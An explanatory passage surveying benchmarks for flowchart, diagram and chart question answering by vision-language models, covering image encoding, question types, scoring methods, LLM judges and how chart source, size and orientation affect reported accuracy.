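# Flowchart, diagram and chart question answering as a test of visual reasoning in vision-language models

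## What does answering a question about a flowchart involve?

In flowchart question answering, a computer system is given a picture of a flowchart and a question about it in ordinary language, and must produce the right answer. Closely related tasks use other diagrams, such as the food webs in a school science book, or charts, such as bar graphs. Most systems tested today are vision-language models (VLMs), which accept images and text as input and answer in text. Researchers combine pictures, questions and an answer key into a benchmark, run a model on it and report how often its answers are right.

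Researchers who ask models about flowcharts usually want to test something more general than the ability to read flowcharts. A flowchart contains little besides boxes, arrows and words, so a model that answers well has presumably read a picture and reasoned about it. The reliability of that inference depends on how the model receives the picture, what the question requires, and how easily someone could answer it without looking at the picture.

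### How a picture reaches the language model

The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes a family of VLMs with a typical three-part design. A vision encoder turns the image into vectors (lists of numbers), a small network called a merger converts these into a form that the language model can use, and the language model writes the answer.

The encoder first cuts the image into small squares called patches. This idea comes from the Vision Transformer, which Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues proposed in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (2020) for recognising objects in photographs. An image of H by W pixels yields N = HW/P² patches of P by P pixels. The encoder turns each patch into a vector, adds another vector marking the patch's position, and then processes the patches as a text model processes words. *A failure of Imagination* (2026) explains that in the earlier Qwen 2.5 VL models,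 the language model simply receives the resulting vectors in its input, along with the words of the question.

Models vary widely in how finely the grid divides the picture. An image of 224 by 224 pixels with 14-pixel patches gives 256 patches. In *Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding*, Brown, Hoang and colleagues (2026) trained their models at that size but doubled each side before testing, giving 1,024 patches, because reading text and charts takes fine detail. Anthropic's *Vision*, the guide to image input for its Claude models, specifies blocks of 28 by 28 pixels, so a 1,000 by 1,000 image becomes 1,296 blocks. OpenAI uses 32-pixel patches for its recent models.

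Image size limits also matter. The flowcharts in the *FlowVQA* benchmark (Singh, Chaurasia and colleagues, 2024) average 1,568 by 5,327 pixels, and Anthropic's newer models shrink any image with a side longer than 2,576 pixels. A flowchart of that average size would shrink to less than half its original height and width, and so would the text in its boxes.

Some recent models drop the separate encoder and feed image patches straight into the language model. Brown and colleagues compared the two designs using the same data and total computing budget. The models without an encoder did worse on questions about images, even after the researchers enlarged the language model to make up for the missing parameters. The remaining gap was widest on benchmarks of text and chart reading. The models in that comparison were small, with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, so the result may not apply to the largest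 ones. It suggests that reading a diagram draws on capacity that a bigger language model doesn't automatically supply.

Patches represent arrows rather poorly. A word in a box may fit into a few neighbouring patches, but a long arrow runs through a dozen or more, each holding a short stretch of line, and nothing in the input marks those stretches as one arrow. Dosovitskiy and colleagues point out that their model starts training with no information about which patches are next to each other and has to learn all spatial relations from examples. Current models have plainly learned many of these relations, but OpenAI warns that its models may struggle with graphs in which line styles vary between solid, dashed and dotted, and Anthropic warns that its models' counts of objects may be only approximate, especially when the objects are small and numerous.

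### A login flowchart and three skills

*SRA* (2026), a paper on flowchart questions, describes a flowchart as a set of nodes that contain text and directed edges that link them. A node is a box or other labelled shape. An edge is a line or arrow that joins two nodes, and it may have an edge label, such as "Yes". The topology of a flowchart is which nodes connect to which, and in what direction, regardless of where the nodes are on the page.

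Take a flowchart for logging in to an account:

- Start → Enter password → Correct?
- Correct? –Yes→ Open account → End
- Correct? –No→ Third attempt?
- Third attempt? –No→ Enter password
- Third attempt? –Yes→ Lock account → End

The flowchart has 7 nodes and 8 edges, and 4 of the edges have labels. Redrawing it from left to right instead of top to bottom would change every position but not the topology.

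The question "How many arrows enter 'Enter password'?" is about a flowchart's structure. The answer is two, because one arrow comes from "Start" and another from "Third attempt?". The model needs the words only to find the box, and then it has to count the arrowheads that touch it. Researchers can test parts of this skill separately. *Signals Are Present, Predictions Fail* (2026) treats the number of arrows into a node, the number out of it and the number in the whole diagram as separate things to read.

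Mapping elements means working out what belongs to what, such as which label goes with which arrow. "No" appears twice in the login flowchart, so the model must match each "No" to the arrow beside it, and that arrow to the right decision. *From Bounding Boxes to Visual Reasoning* (2026), which describes a tool for producing training questions, includes a template for questions about where the flow goes next, given a decision and its result. In the login flowchart, if the result of "Correct?" is "No", the flow goes to "Third attempt?". A model that confused the two "No" arrows would give the plausible but wrong answer "Enter password".

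Some questions also require following a path. The shortest route from "Start" to "End" takes four arrows, through "Enter password", "Correct?" and "Open account", while the route through "Lock account" takes at least five. To answer reliably, a model has to follow several arrows in order and compare the alternatives. *When Can Text Replace Vision?* (2026) makes a similar distinction between recovering a local relation, such as which nodes come directly before or after a given one, and following several arrows, as in finding the length of the shortest path.

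The skills are not independent. Following a path requires reading the flowchart's structure at every step and, at a decision, usually its labels as well. A wrong answer to a path question therefore does not show which skill failed.

Right answers can be ambiguous too, because they don't always require reading the flowchart. "What happens after the third wrong password?" can be answered by following "No" from "Correct?" and then "Yes" from "Third attempt?" to "Lock account". But anyone who has forgotten a bank password could give the same answer without seeing the flowchart, and so could a language model trained on a lot of text about passwords. The answer earns full marks either way. If the flowchart said "Show hint" instead of "Lock account", the same guess would be wrong.

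### Turning answers into scores

Accuracy is the share of questions that a model answers correctly. It means little without the chance level, the average score from random guessing, which is 50% for yes/no questions and 25% for questions with four options. The chance level also depends on the range of possible answers. In *Signals Are Present, Predictions Fail*, the number of arrows into a node could range from 0 to 4 in one set of diagrams and from 1 to 4 in another, so guessing each number equally often would be right 20% of the time in the first set and 25% in the second. Questions with free-text answers have no such simple chance level, though the locked account shows that guessing can work there too.

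A different kind of test asks the model to write out the whole diagram as a list of nodes and edges. Accuracy fits this poorly, because a model can both invent edges and miss them. Researchers use two other measures. Precision is the share of the model's edges that are really in the picture, and recall is the share of the picture's edges that the model found. F1 combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

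Suppose a model copies the login flowchart correctly except that it draws the "No" arrow from "Third attempt?" to "Correct?" instead of to "Enter password". Of the 8 edges it draws, 7 are right, so precision is 7/8. It finds 7 of the 8 true edges, so recall is also 7/8, and edge F1 is 0.875. If it had left that arrow out, precision would have been 1 and F1 about 0.93. A misplaced arrow lowers F1 more than a missing one because it reduces both precision and recall, while a missing arrow reduces only recall.

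The flowchart the model drew has a fairly good edge F1 of 0.875, but a user who mistypes a password never gets to type another, because the flow loops between "Correct?" and "Third attempt?". The number of arrows entering "Enter password" has also dropped from two to one. The shortest route from "Start" to "End" still has length four. One wrong edge can make some answers wrong without affecting others, so edge F1 and question accuracy don't necessarily rise and fall together.

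### From photographs to flowcharts

Questions about photographs came first, and a model could guess many of the answers from the wording of the question alone. *Multimodal Deep Learning* (2023) reports that in an influential photograph dataset from 2015, "tennis" was the right answer to 41% of the questions beginning "What sport is", and "2" to 39% of those beginning "How many". The answer to the login flowchart question was also "two", so a model might have guessed it without looking at the chart. *Quantifying and Alleviating the Language Prior Problem in Visual Question Answering* (2019) recounts that answering "yes" to every question beginning "Do you see a" gave 87% accuracy.

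One remedy was to collect pairs of similar photographs for which the same question has different answers. *Making the V in VQA Matter* (2016) reports that this raised the entropy of the answers (a measure of how unpredictable they are) by 56%, though it did not balance them perfectly.

Kembhavi, Salvato and colleagues (2016) observed in *A Diagram Is Worth A Dozen Images* that people draw diagrams to convey information and so tend to leave out the background clutter, texture and shading that complicate photographs. They used image search to find more than 5,000 diagrams on primary-school science topics for their dataset, AI2D, which also has more than 15,000 questions with four options each.

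Their system first turned the diagram into a graph of its parts and their relations, then looked for the relation that best matched the question. It reached 38.47% accuracy, compared with 32.90% for a standard model for answering questions about photographs, trained on the same diagrams, and 25% for chance. Even finding the text was hard at the time. An off-the-shelf text reader had a precision of 0.2 and a recall of 0.46 on these diagrams. The team's own method achieved 0.89 and 0.75, raising F1 from about 0.28 to 0.81.

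The diagrams in AI2D are uncluttered, but questions about them still require outside knowledge. An arrow in a food chain means that one thing eats another, while an arrow in a water cycle usually marks a change such as evaporation. Both the arrows and some knowledge of biology help in answering what happens to the foxes in a food chain if the plants die off.

Kahou, Michalski and colleagues (2017) went further in *FigureQA* and generated everything with a program. They argued that real images mix visual reasoning with common sense, and that artificial ones let researchers study the reasoning by itself. FigureQA has over 100,000 line plots, bar graphs and pie charts and more than a million yes/no questions, split equally between the two answers. The program computes the correct answers from the data behind each chart. A model that saw only the questions scored 50.01%, almost exactly chance,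 so the balancing had worked. The best model that also saw the charts scored 72.40%, and people scored 91.21% on a sample. Most later chart datasets also used questions generated from templates, until *ChartQA* (2022) used human-written questions about real charts.

*FlowchartQA* (Tannert, Feighelstein and colleagues, 2023) applied the same method to flowcharts, with nearly a million images and about six million questions. Its program joins boxes at random and fills them with random words. One sample question is whether "submetallic" is below "bicapsular fastened", which knowledge of the world can't help answer. Random guessing would score 32.58%. The paper's model scored 34.96% without the image and 73.98% with it.

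That last figure is close to FigureQA's 72.40%, but the chance levels differ. FigureQA's best model covered about 45% of the distance from chance to a perfect score, the FlowchartQA model about 61%, and the AI2D system only 18%. Because the benchmarks differ in difficulty, these percentages don't measure progress between 2016 and 2023. All three come from small networks trained for the task, not from current VLMs.

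Flowcharts thus seemed to offer a purer test than photographs, because they have little clutter and an exact answer key, and the questions depend more on connections than on familiarity with the scene. Singh and colleagues added that flowcharts force a reader to follow steps in order and in the right direction, and they wanted to test whether models could follow visual information "without any pre-existing knowledge". Yet they built their own flowcharts largely from how-to articles, whose steps make sense, and they criticised FlowchartQA for its randomly generated charts. Sensible wording brings the test closer to real use, since people don't draw flowcharts with random words, but it allows guesses like the one about the locked account, which random words block.

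## What do the different question types test?

Researchers usually sort a benchmark's questions into types, each aimed at a particular skill, and report a score for each type as well as a total. FlowVQA (2024) has four types. What a type tests depends largely on how the charts and questions were created.

### From article to flowchart

Singh and colleagues started with how-to articles from the websites WikiHow and Instructables, and with short pieces of program code. They had GPT-4, OpenAI's language model, break each article into steps and tag every step as a start, process, decision, input, output or end. For code, GPT-4 wrote an outline of the program instead. In a second request, GPT-4 turned the steps into a script for Mermaid, a program that draws graphs from written descriptions. The tags determined the shape of each node, such as a diamond for a decision.

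If the login flowchart were made this way, it would start as lines like "PROCESS: Enter password" and "DECISION: Correct?". The Mermaid script would then list its 8 edges, including one labeled "Yes" from "Correct?" to "Open account".

FlowVQA's instructions to GPT-4 allowed only one start per chart and only "Yes" and "No" as the outcomes of a decision, so a choice among three options had to become two decisions. FlowVQA therefore can't test how well a model reads a three-way branch or a process that begins in several places at once.

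GPT-4 also wrote the questions for three of the four types, with three wordings of each answer. It worked from the tagged steps and the Mermaid script, not the picture. A program produced the topological questions by filling in templates. To compute the answers, it converted each script into an adjacency matrix, a table with a row and a column for every node and a 1 wherever an arrow leads from the row's node to the column's node. The login flowchart would give a 7 by 7 table with eight 1s, and the column for "Enter password" would add up to 2, the number of arrows that lead to that node.

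Five annotators then spent ten days rating the charts and GPT-4's questions. They dropped about 10% of the charts and about half of the questions. Fact retrieval questions fell from 8,932 to 4,532, applied scenario questions from 9,138 to 4,576 and flow referential questions from 7,262 to 3,713. The annotators discarded questions that rated below average, a rule that tends to remove about half of any set, whatever its quality. They didn't review the topological questions.

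### Four questions about one login

Each of FlowVQA's types can be illustrated on the login flowchart:

| Type | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Fact retrieval | On which attempt does a wrong password lock the account? | The third |
| Applied scenario | Maria is back from holiday and has just mistyped her password for the second time. What should she do now? | Enter the password again |
| Flow referential | If I have just answered "No" at "Third attempt?", what are the next two steps? | "Enter password", then "Correct?" |
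| Topological | How many nodes are in the flowchart? | 7 |

Fact retrieval questions are meant to require only finding the right node and reading it, but in practice they are not clearly separated from the other types. One published example, about a chart for making a solar lamp from a glass jar, is "What should be done if the glass jar is not frosted?" The answer is to frost it with spray or insert tracing paper, and finding it presumably requires following a "No" arrow from a decision node.

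An applied scenario question is based on the same step of the same chart. Michael has forgotten to frost his jar and has no spray, but remembers that he has some tracing paper. What should he do? The instructions to GPT-4 called for a story with names and distracting details, and for an answer that follows directly from the steps, without further logical processing. Much of the difficulty therefore lies in matching the story to a node.

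*SRA* treats applied scenario questions differently, as the only type that depends heavily on reasoning about how steps relate. Its method replaces the plain links in a text version of the chart with relations such as "condition" or "cause". For Qwen-2.5 72B, a language model working from that text, this raised applied scenario accuracy from 63.6% to 73.1%, while flow referential and topological scores barely changed. The two views may not conflict, because the result shows only that knowing what the steps mean helps with these questions, and matching a story to a node would also require that.

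The types are also hard to tell apart. *SRA* includes a small language model trained to identify applied scenario questions, and it was right 85.8% of the time. Most of its mistakes were fact retrieval and flow referential questions misclassified as applied scenario questions.

Flow referential questions are about a section of the chart, usually around a decision, and can require tracing the arrows forwards or backwards. Some also depend on how steps are counted. GPT-4's sample questions call the current position the "zeroeth" step, so if that step is answering "No" at "Third attempt?", the first step is "Enter password" and the second is "Correct?". A model that counted the "No" as step one would give "Enter password" as the second step, even if it followed the arrows correctly.

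Topological questions test several skills: counting nodes or edges, finding the largest number of arrows into or out of any one node, checking whether one node directly precedes another, and measuring the shortest path between two nodes. A low score could therefore come from poor counting, poor path following or both. The answers are exact, so a model that counts 18 nodes in a 19-node chart, which is about the average size in FlowVQA, gets no credit.

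### How the mix of questions sets the total

GPT-4V, the version of GPT-4 that accepts images, had the best results in the original 2024 tests. Singh and colleagues tried three prompts: a plain request for a short answer, an instruction to reason step by step, and worked examples in text that matched the question type. The last two columns below are calculated from the published scores for each question type.

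| Prompt for GPT-4V | Fact retrieval | Applied scenario | Flow referential | Topological | Printed total | Weighted by test counts | Plain mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 90.72 | 82.24 | 63.79 | 40.62 | 61.22 | 62.9 | 69.3 |
| Step by step | 72.79 | 69.94 | 73.50 | 58.25 | 65.57 | 66.1 | 68.6 |
| Worked examples | 89.02 | 89.92 | 81.41 | 46.72 | 68.42 | 69.7 | 76.8 |

Step-by-step reasoning raised the topological score by almost 18 points and lowered the fact retrieval score by about as much. It's unclear why fact retrieval fell. Google's Gemini Pro gained a point on fact retrieval with the same prompt change, so step-by-step reasoning doesn't always hurt on easy questions.

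The test set has 1,878 fact retrieval, 1,936 applied scenario, 1,585 flow referential and 4,076 topological questions. Topological questions make up 43% of the set, and this uneven mix explains most of the gap between the best prompt's reported total of 68.42 and the plain mean of its four type scores, 76.8. Weighting those scores by question count gives 69.7, which is close to the reported total but doesn't match it exactly.

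The mix even decides which prompt looks better. By printed total, step-by-step reasoning beats the plain prompt by more than 4 points. By plain mean, it loses by 0.7. Suppose a share p of the questions is topological and the other three types split the rest equally. GPT-4V's total is then

- 40.62p + 78.92(1 − p) with the plain prompt
- 58.25p + 72.08(1 − p) with the step-by-step prompt

The two are equal when p is about 0.28. Below that share the plain prompt wins, and above it the step-by-step prompt does.

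Topological questions make up 43% of FlowVQA largely because annotators discarded half of the questions GPT-4 wrote but reviewed none of those the program generated. If they had kept every question, the topological share would have been about 30%, and the two prompts' overall scores would have been within a point of each other, assuming the same score on each question type.

Other benchmarks instead have more questions about locating elements than about tracing pathways. Of the 1,618 questions in *ReactBench* (2026), which uses diagrams of chemical reactions, 835 are about locating elements and only 167 are about tracing pathways. A model could do well overall while failing most of the tracing questions.

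### Positions, connections and summaries

FlowchartQA, which uses random boxes and random words, divides its questions into geometric and topological ones. The 10 geometric templates cover position on the page, such as which node is leftmost or whether one node is above another. The 26 topological templates cover how the nodes are connected. Changing the layout can change the answers to geometric questions but not to topological ones. FlowVQA has no geometric question type.

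"Topological" covers an even wider range of questions here than in FlowVQA. One template is about whether a given node is in the graph, which takes only a search for its label. Another is about a node's eccentricity, the distance from it to the farthest node. In the login flowchart, "Start" has an eccentricity of 4, because "Lock account" and "End" are four arrows away and every other node is nearer. Getting that answer reliably requires finding the shortest path from "Start" to each of the other six nodes.

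Tannert and colleagues balanced the questions so that each template appears equally often, as does each answer within a template, except for answers that are node labels. Their model scored 71.65% on geometric questions and 74.87% on topological ones. The overall score of 73.98% is closer to the topological score because 26 of the 36 templates are topological, but the two scores are so close that the mix of questions has little effect on the total.

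The small model's 74.87% doesn't show that it reads connections better than GPT-4V, which scored 40.62%, because the small model had trained on millions of questions from the same templates and chose from up to five options. In one published example, the options for the number of nodes are 3, 6, 8, 9 and 12, and the answer is 8. A model that counted 7 could still pick 8, whereas in FlowVQA its answer of 7 would be wrong.

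When the researchers kept the pretrained image and text encoders fixed and trained only the layers that connect them and produce the answer, the geometric score fell to 47.14% and the topological score to 62.10%. Geometric questions, which ask about position, apparently depended more than topological ones on adapting the encoders to flowcharts.

Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *First Multi-Dimensional Evaluation of Flowchart Comprehension for Multimodal Large Language Models*, took 500 real flowcharts from web searches and had people write the questions, with optional help from a GPT-like model. Their benchmark, FlowCE, has five groups of about 100 questions each. GPT-4o, OpenAI's successor to GPT-4V, got the best average, 56.63:

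| FlowCE group | Task | GPT-4o's score (2024) |
|---|---|---|
| Logical verification | Say whether a stated relation between nodes holds | 83.81 |
| Information extraction | List all the text, or the text in certain nodes | 17.04 |
| Localization recognition | Say where nodes are relative to one another | 44.80 |
| Reasoning | Make a decision using the chart | 57.60 |
| Summarization | Summarise the process | 79.90 |

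One published example of localization recognition, which sounds like FlowchartQA's geometric type, is about the nodes above and below a step in a patient's treatment. In a chart drawn from top to bottom, though, the node above is usually also the previous step, so a model could answer from either position or the arrows. FlowchartQA separates position from sequence by using different templates for "above" and "direct predecessor".

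The narrowest tests isolate a single skill as far as possible. *FlowLearn* (2024) draws a red box around one piece of text and asks for the words inside, so the model doesn't have to work out where to look. It also includes tasks that ask the model to count nodes or arrows. Another task, writing Mermaid code for the whole chart, combines reading text, finding arrows and getting their directions right. Applied scenarios and summaries also test more than one skill, since they require understanding the steps as well as reading the chart.

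In *Beyond End-to-End VLMs*, Ye, Dash and colleagues (2024) tested GPT-4o on FlowVQA's two harder question types, topological and flow referential. They replaced the picture with a correct text version of the graph and gave the model tools for counting nodes and finding paths. Topological accuracy reached 99.76% or 100%, depending on the text format, but flow referential accuracy was only about 71–72%. Topological questions thus depend almost entirely on reading the graph correctly from the picture and doing exact operations on it. Flow referential questions also require something else, such as interpreting the wording or the counting convention, and some of their answer keys may be wrong.

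### Grading answers in free text

FlowchartQA's multiple-choice answers can be scored without interpretation. Singh and colleagues scored FlowVQA's free-text answers by majority vote among three language models used as judges: GPT-3.5, Llama 2 70B and Mixtral 8x7B. Each judge received the question, the three accepted wordings of the answer and the tested model's answer, generated its reasoning, and then labelled the answer correct or incorrect.

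The judges saw neither the flowchart nor the text behind it, so they couldn't misread the chart, but they also couldn't detect a wrong answer key or a second valid answer. Suppose the question is "What happens after a wrong password?" and the key is "The system checks whether it was the third attempt". A model that answers "You enter it again" is right about the first two attempts, but a judge with only the key can't verify that.

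Judges also differ in strictness. On charts about workshop projects, accuracy was 57.7% with Llama 2 as judge and 65.4% with Mixtral. On charts made from code, accuracy was 62.9%, 63.3% and 63.8% with the three individual judges, but 61.7% by majority vote. The majority figure can be lower than all three when one judge accepts an answer that the other two reject. Ye and colleagues instead took three votes from GPT-4o alone, which can reduce random errors but not a consistent bias.

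FlowCE uses three scoring methods. Logical verification is a yes/no task with simple accuracy, and one model that answered yes every time scored 50.48. For information extraction, a formula rewards correct pieces of text and penalises extra ones:

score = (correct pieces found / pieces in the key) × 0.8^(number of extra pieces)

Asked for the text in the login flowchart's two decision nodes, a model that lists all seven nodes finds both but adds five extras, so it scores 0.8⁵, or about 33%. A model that lists only one of the two scores 50%. GPT-4o's score of 17.04 may therefore reflect listing too much as well as failing to find the right text.

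GPT-4 grades the other three groups, giving 0 to 5 points for reasoning and localization and 1 to 10 for summaries. Even the worst summary earns 10%, and guessing earns about 50% on logical verification, so the average of 56.63 combines scores with different baselines.

Zhang and colleagues also had five people grade GPT-4o's answers. Their scores were higher than GPT-4's for localization (58.4 versus 44.8) and reasoning (62.6 versus 57.6), but lower for summaries (75.9 versus 79.9). Their scores for a weaker model, LLaVA-1.6 13B, differed from GPT-4's in the same directions.

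The correlation between human and GPT-4 scores was nevertheless 0.97 for localization. Correlation measures whether two graders' scores rise and fall together, so a judge that always gave one point less than a person would correlate perfectly with that person without ever agreeing. Cohen's kappa measures agreement, with 0 for the agreement expected by chance and 1 for perfect agreement. The paper's main text gives an average of 0.90 for "Cohen's Kappa coefficient and correlation", but its appendix gives kappas of 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.49 for LLaVA. The appendix figures fit the 14-point gap better. GPT-4's grades seem good enough to rank a strong model above a weak one, but not to measure how well either reads flowcharts.

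### When one model writes the chart, the questions and the answers

GPT-4 wrote FlowVQA's charts and most of its questions, and GPT-4V then scored highest. Some of the problems this could cause are harmless. If GPT-4 misunderstood an article about solar lamps, the chart would be wrong about lamps, but a question based on the chart would still have a consistent answer.

Mistakes in the answer key matter more. To write a flow referential question, GPT-4 had to trace a path through its own script, which is close to the skill the question is supposed to test. GPT-4's fact retrieval questions drew on the tagged steps, which could contain details missing from the picture. The annotators had to catch such cases.

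The phrasing of GPT-4's questions might also have favored GPT-4V, a closely related model, but the scores don't show a consistent advantage. If the phrasing helped, GPT-4V's lead over Gemini Pro should be larger on GPT-4's three question types than on the topological questions, which a program generated. With the plain prompt, GPT-4V led by 10.6, 12.0 and 28.5 points on GPT-4's types and by 6.8 on topological questions. With step-by-step prompting, it led by 16 points on topological questions but trailed by more than 8 on both fact retrieval and applied scenarios, two of GPT-4's types. A better test would be to have another model write new questions about the same charts and see whether the ranking changes.

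### Results for newer models

The newest published FlowVQA scores by question type appear to be for GPT-4o, itself a 2024 model. Ye and colleagues tested it on 2,005 of the questions, and *SRA* reports scores on 1,978:

| GPT-4o, reading the image | Fact retrieval | Applied scenario | Flow referential | Topological | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ye and colleagues (2024) | 73.83 | 68.16 | 69.80 | 58.91 | 65.69 |
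| *SRA* (2026) | 69.5 | 65.6 | 68.8 | 57.9 | 63.7 |

GPT-4o scored much lower than GPT-4V on fact retrieval and much higher on topological questions, but its scores are close to those GPT-4V got with step-by-step prompting (72.79, 69.94, 73.50 and 58.25). The judges and question samples also differ, so the change can't be attributed to the model alone. GPT-4o's four scores are closer together, so the mix of question types affects the total less. The plain mean for the 2024 test is 67.7, 2 points above the total. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from the same period, did better overall, with 76.61%.

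More recent work on flowcharts uses other questions. *Signals Are Present, Predictions Fail* edits charts from FlowVQA and tests Qwen3-VL 8B on one property at a time, such as whether a chart has 7, 8, 9 or 10 edges. *From Bounding Boxes to Visual Reasoning* tests a model of the same family and size with one question of each of 12 types for each of 20 flowcharts, so every type counts equally in the average. The model's average rose from 41.0% to 76.1% after training on generated questions. Its score on the hardest type rose from 4.5% to 34.8%, so it still mostly lacked that skill despite its higher average.

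*FeynmanBench* (2026) tests 19 models, including larger ones such as GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on Feynman diagrams, which physicists use to depict interactions between particles. It finds that recognising individual parts of a diagram is still substantially easier for the models than reasoning that depends on how the parts connect.

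## Does it matter where a flowchart comes from and how it is drawn?

A model could score well on neatly generated flowcharts and still fail on a scanned page from a manual. The total score wouldn't show this, so researchers often split results by source. But charts from different sources usually differ in several ways at once. A chart of a short program tends to have fewer boxes than a chart of a how-to article, its boxes contain a different kind of text, and people may ask different questions about it. If a model does better on program charts, any of these differences could be the reason.

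The two effects that most need separating are those of drawing style and complexity. Sketching the login flowchart on a whiteboard would change its style but not its topology, while adding a branch for forgotten passwords would make it more complex even if the style stayed the same.

### Three sources in one style

Singh and colleagues drew all of FlowVQA's charts with Mermaid, from top to bottom and at the same width, so a split by source compares subject matter and size. It isn't a test of drawing style at all. The last three columns give GPT-4V's accuracy in 2024 with each prompt:

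| Source | Charts | Average nodes | Average height (pixels) | Plain | Step by step | Worked examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WikiHow | 1,121 | 21.8 | 5,552 | 60.98 | 67.84 | 63.33 |
| Instructables | 701 | 19.8 | 6,630 | 60.78 | 70.89 | 72.25 |
| Code | 450 | 9.9 | 2,738 | 62.65 | 47.71 | 64.83 |

Each source has the lowest score once. With the plain prompt, the three scores are within 2 points of one another. That ranking could easily be due to chance, because code charts account for about 16% of FlowVQA's questions, or roughly 1,500 in the test set, and a score based on 1,500 questions has a standard error of about 1.2 points.

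The 15-point fall on code charts with step-by-step reasoning is too large for that. It is probably not a misprint, because weighting the three step-by-step scores by each source's number of questions gives 65.6, which matches GPT-4V's printed total of 65.57. The mix of question types doesn't seem to explain the fall either. Code charts have about 8 questions each and WikiHow charts nearly 11, probably because GPT-4 was told to write fewer questions about short charts. The program-generated topological questions therefore probably make up a larger share for code. Step-by-step reasoning raised GPT-4V's score on topological questions by almost 18 points, so its code score should have risen. With the same prompt, Gemini Pro, InternLM-XComposer2 and Qwen-VL-chat all did best on code charts, so the problem seems specific to GPT-4V.

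The scores for the prompt with worked examples are less trustworthy. Gemini Pro's reported average with that prompt is 61.41, the same as its score on code charts, but it scored only 54.12 on WikiHow and 60.12 on Instructables. The average of these three scores must be below 61.41, so at least one of the reported numbers is wrong.

### Bigger charts, smaller print

Chart size has a more regular effect. Averaged over all models and prompts, accuracy falls as the number of nodes rises:

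| Nodes in the chart | 0–8 | 8–17 | 17–26 | 26–35 | 35–44 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (%) | 51.73 | 45.74 | 44.60 | 40.35 | 38.99 |

This drop of almost 13 points may have causes other than trouble following complicated diagrams. Counting 40 boxes is harder than counting 8, even if every connection is simple. Larger charts also lose more detail when a model shrinks them. Qwen-VL-chat resizes every image to 448 by 448 pixels, which reduces the height of an average WikiHow chart by a factor of 12 and the height of an average code chart by a factor of 6. The width shrinks by a factor of only 3.5 in both cases, so the letters are squashed as well as small.

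Average scores across all 17 combinations of model and prompt are nearly the same for the three sources: 46.2 for WikiHow, 45.9 for Instructables and 45.6 for code. Code charts should be easier because they have about half as many nodes as the others, so something else about the charts or their questions apparently cancels that advantage. The cause could be a larger share of topological questions or unfamiliar text in the boxes. One could test this by comparing code and WikiHow charts of the same size on the same question type, but Singh and colleagues report results by source and by node count separately.

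### Turning a chart upside down

Singh and colleagues also tested orientation, which changes how a chart is drawn but not its topology. They took 1,500 chart-question pairs that the models had answered correctly with step-by-step reasoning, and edited the Mermaid scripts so that each chart ran from bottom to top. On the inverted charts, GPT-4V's accuracy was 85.71% and Qwen-VL-chat's was 76.09%. They compare both figures with 100% and attribute the drops to directional bias.

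The 100% is a product of how they chose the questions. A model sometimes gets a question right by luck, and a test limited to its right answers includes all of its lucky ones. Some of those would turn out wrong on a second try even if nobody touched the chart. If q is the chance that the model answers a given question correctly on any one try, the expected accuracy when it repeats the questions it got right is

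expected repeat accuracy = (average of q²) / (average of q)

This equals 100% only if q is always 0 or 1. Suppose that out of 100 questions, a model always gets 50 right, has a 50% chance on each of another 30, and never gets the other 20. It will answer about 65 correctly on the first run, close to GPT-4V's 65.57%. On a second run with the same upright charts, it would get the 50 right again but only about half of the other 15, for a total of about 57.5 out of 65, or 88%. In this invented case, luck would explain all but about 3 points of GPT-4V's drop.

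If GPT-4V's answers were perfectly repeatable, the inversion would account for all 14 points. Rerunning the unchanged charts would show how much of the difference came from random variation in the answers, but Singh and colleagues report no such rerun. They fixed the temperature, the setting that controls randomness in a model's answers, but this limits variation without necessarily removing it.

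Qwen-VL-chat's larger drop does not show a stronger bias either. Its accuracy on the full test with this prompt was only 36.19%, so more of its right answers may have been lucky guesses. A better test would ask every question in both orientations. That would also count the questions that a model gets wrong on the upright chart but right on the inverted one, which the original selection excluded.

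*Seeing vs. Counting* (2026) provides further evidence that direction matters. It tests multimodal models on drawings of known graphs and reports that, on large grids, they miss horizontal edges more often than vertical ones. Showing the models rotated views together with close-ups of pairs of nodes fixes the problem. Because this fix combines two changes, it doesn't show how much of the improvement comes from rotation.

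### Charts from papers and charts from a script

*FlowLearn* has a wider gap between its sources. One part consists of 3,858 flowcharts from scientific papers. The other has 10,000 simulated charts, which a script generated with Mermaid by joining 3 to 10 nodes that contain random English words. The script also varies the background color, the orientation and whether lines are solid, bold or dashed. The paper tested models available in April 2024 on both parts:

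| Accuracy (%) | Claude 3 Opus | GPT-4V | Gemini Pro Vision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading marked text, scientific | 44 | 51 | 43 |
| Reading marked text, simulated | 83 | 75 | 69 |
| True or false, scientific | 61 | 68 | 62 |
| True or false, simulated: an arrow joins A and B | 56 | 52 | 61 |
| True or false, simulated: an arrow points from A to B | 34 | 38 | 40 |

Neither text reading nor judging statements allows a fair comparison between scientific and simulated charts, though the scientific ones look harder on the first task and easier on the second. For the simulated charts, the text in the answer key comes from the files that define the pictures, so it is exact. For the scientific charts, it comes from PaddleOCR, an automatic text reader that can make mistakes, and a model has to match the key's wording exactly to get credit.

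The true/false statements differ even more. Those about scientific charts come mostly from figure captions, and annotators changed a few words to make the false versions. A model can sometimes judge such a statement from the general subject of the figure. Each simulated statement is about one arrow between two random words, so a model can judge it only from the arrow. Scores below 50% on the simulated statements are partly due to grading, because an answer that contained neither "true" nor "false", or both, counted as wrong.

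*FlowLearn* tests edge recovery only on simulated charts, by asking models for Mermaid code. Claude 3 Opus had a node F1 of 0.94 but an edge F1 of 0.30. Gemini Pro Vision scored 0.75 and 0.25, and GPT-4V 0.72 and 0.22. An edge counts as correct only if both of its ends and its direction are right, so misspelling a node also makes its edges wrong, but Claude misspelled too few nodes for that to explain its low edge score. The charts are also too small for size to be the main problem. The scores pool all colors, orientations and line types, so they don't show whether some drawings were harder than others. The scientific charts have no answer key for edges, so the scores also don't show whether a chart's source affects how well models read connections.

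### One program, three drawings

Comparing different drawings of the same thing avoids much of this confusion. In *Flow2Code*, He, Zeng and colleagues (2025) started with 5,622 pieces of code in 15 programming languages and made three flowcharts of each, 16,866 in all. They used Visustin, a program that converts code to flowcharts, to draw a basic code flowchart and another in Unified Modeling Language (UML), a standard notation for software diagrams. For the third, the pseudocode chart, GPT-4o rewrote the text in each node as plain English and Graphviz drew the result.

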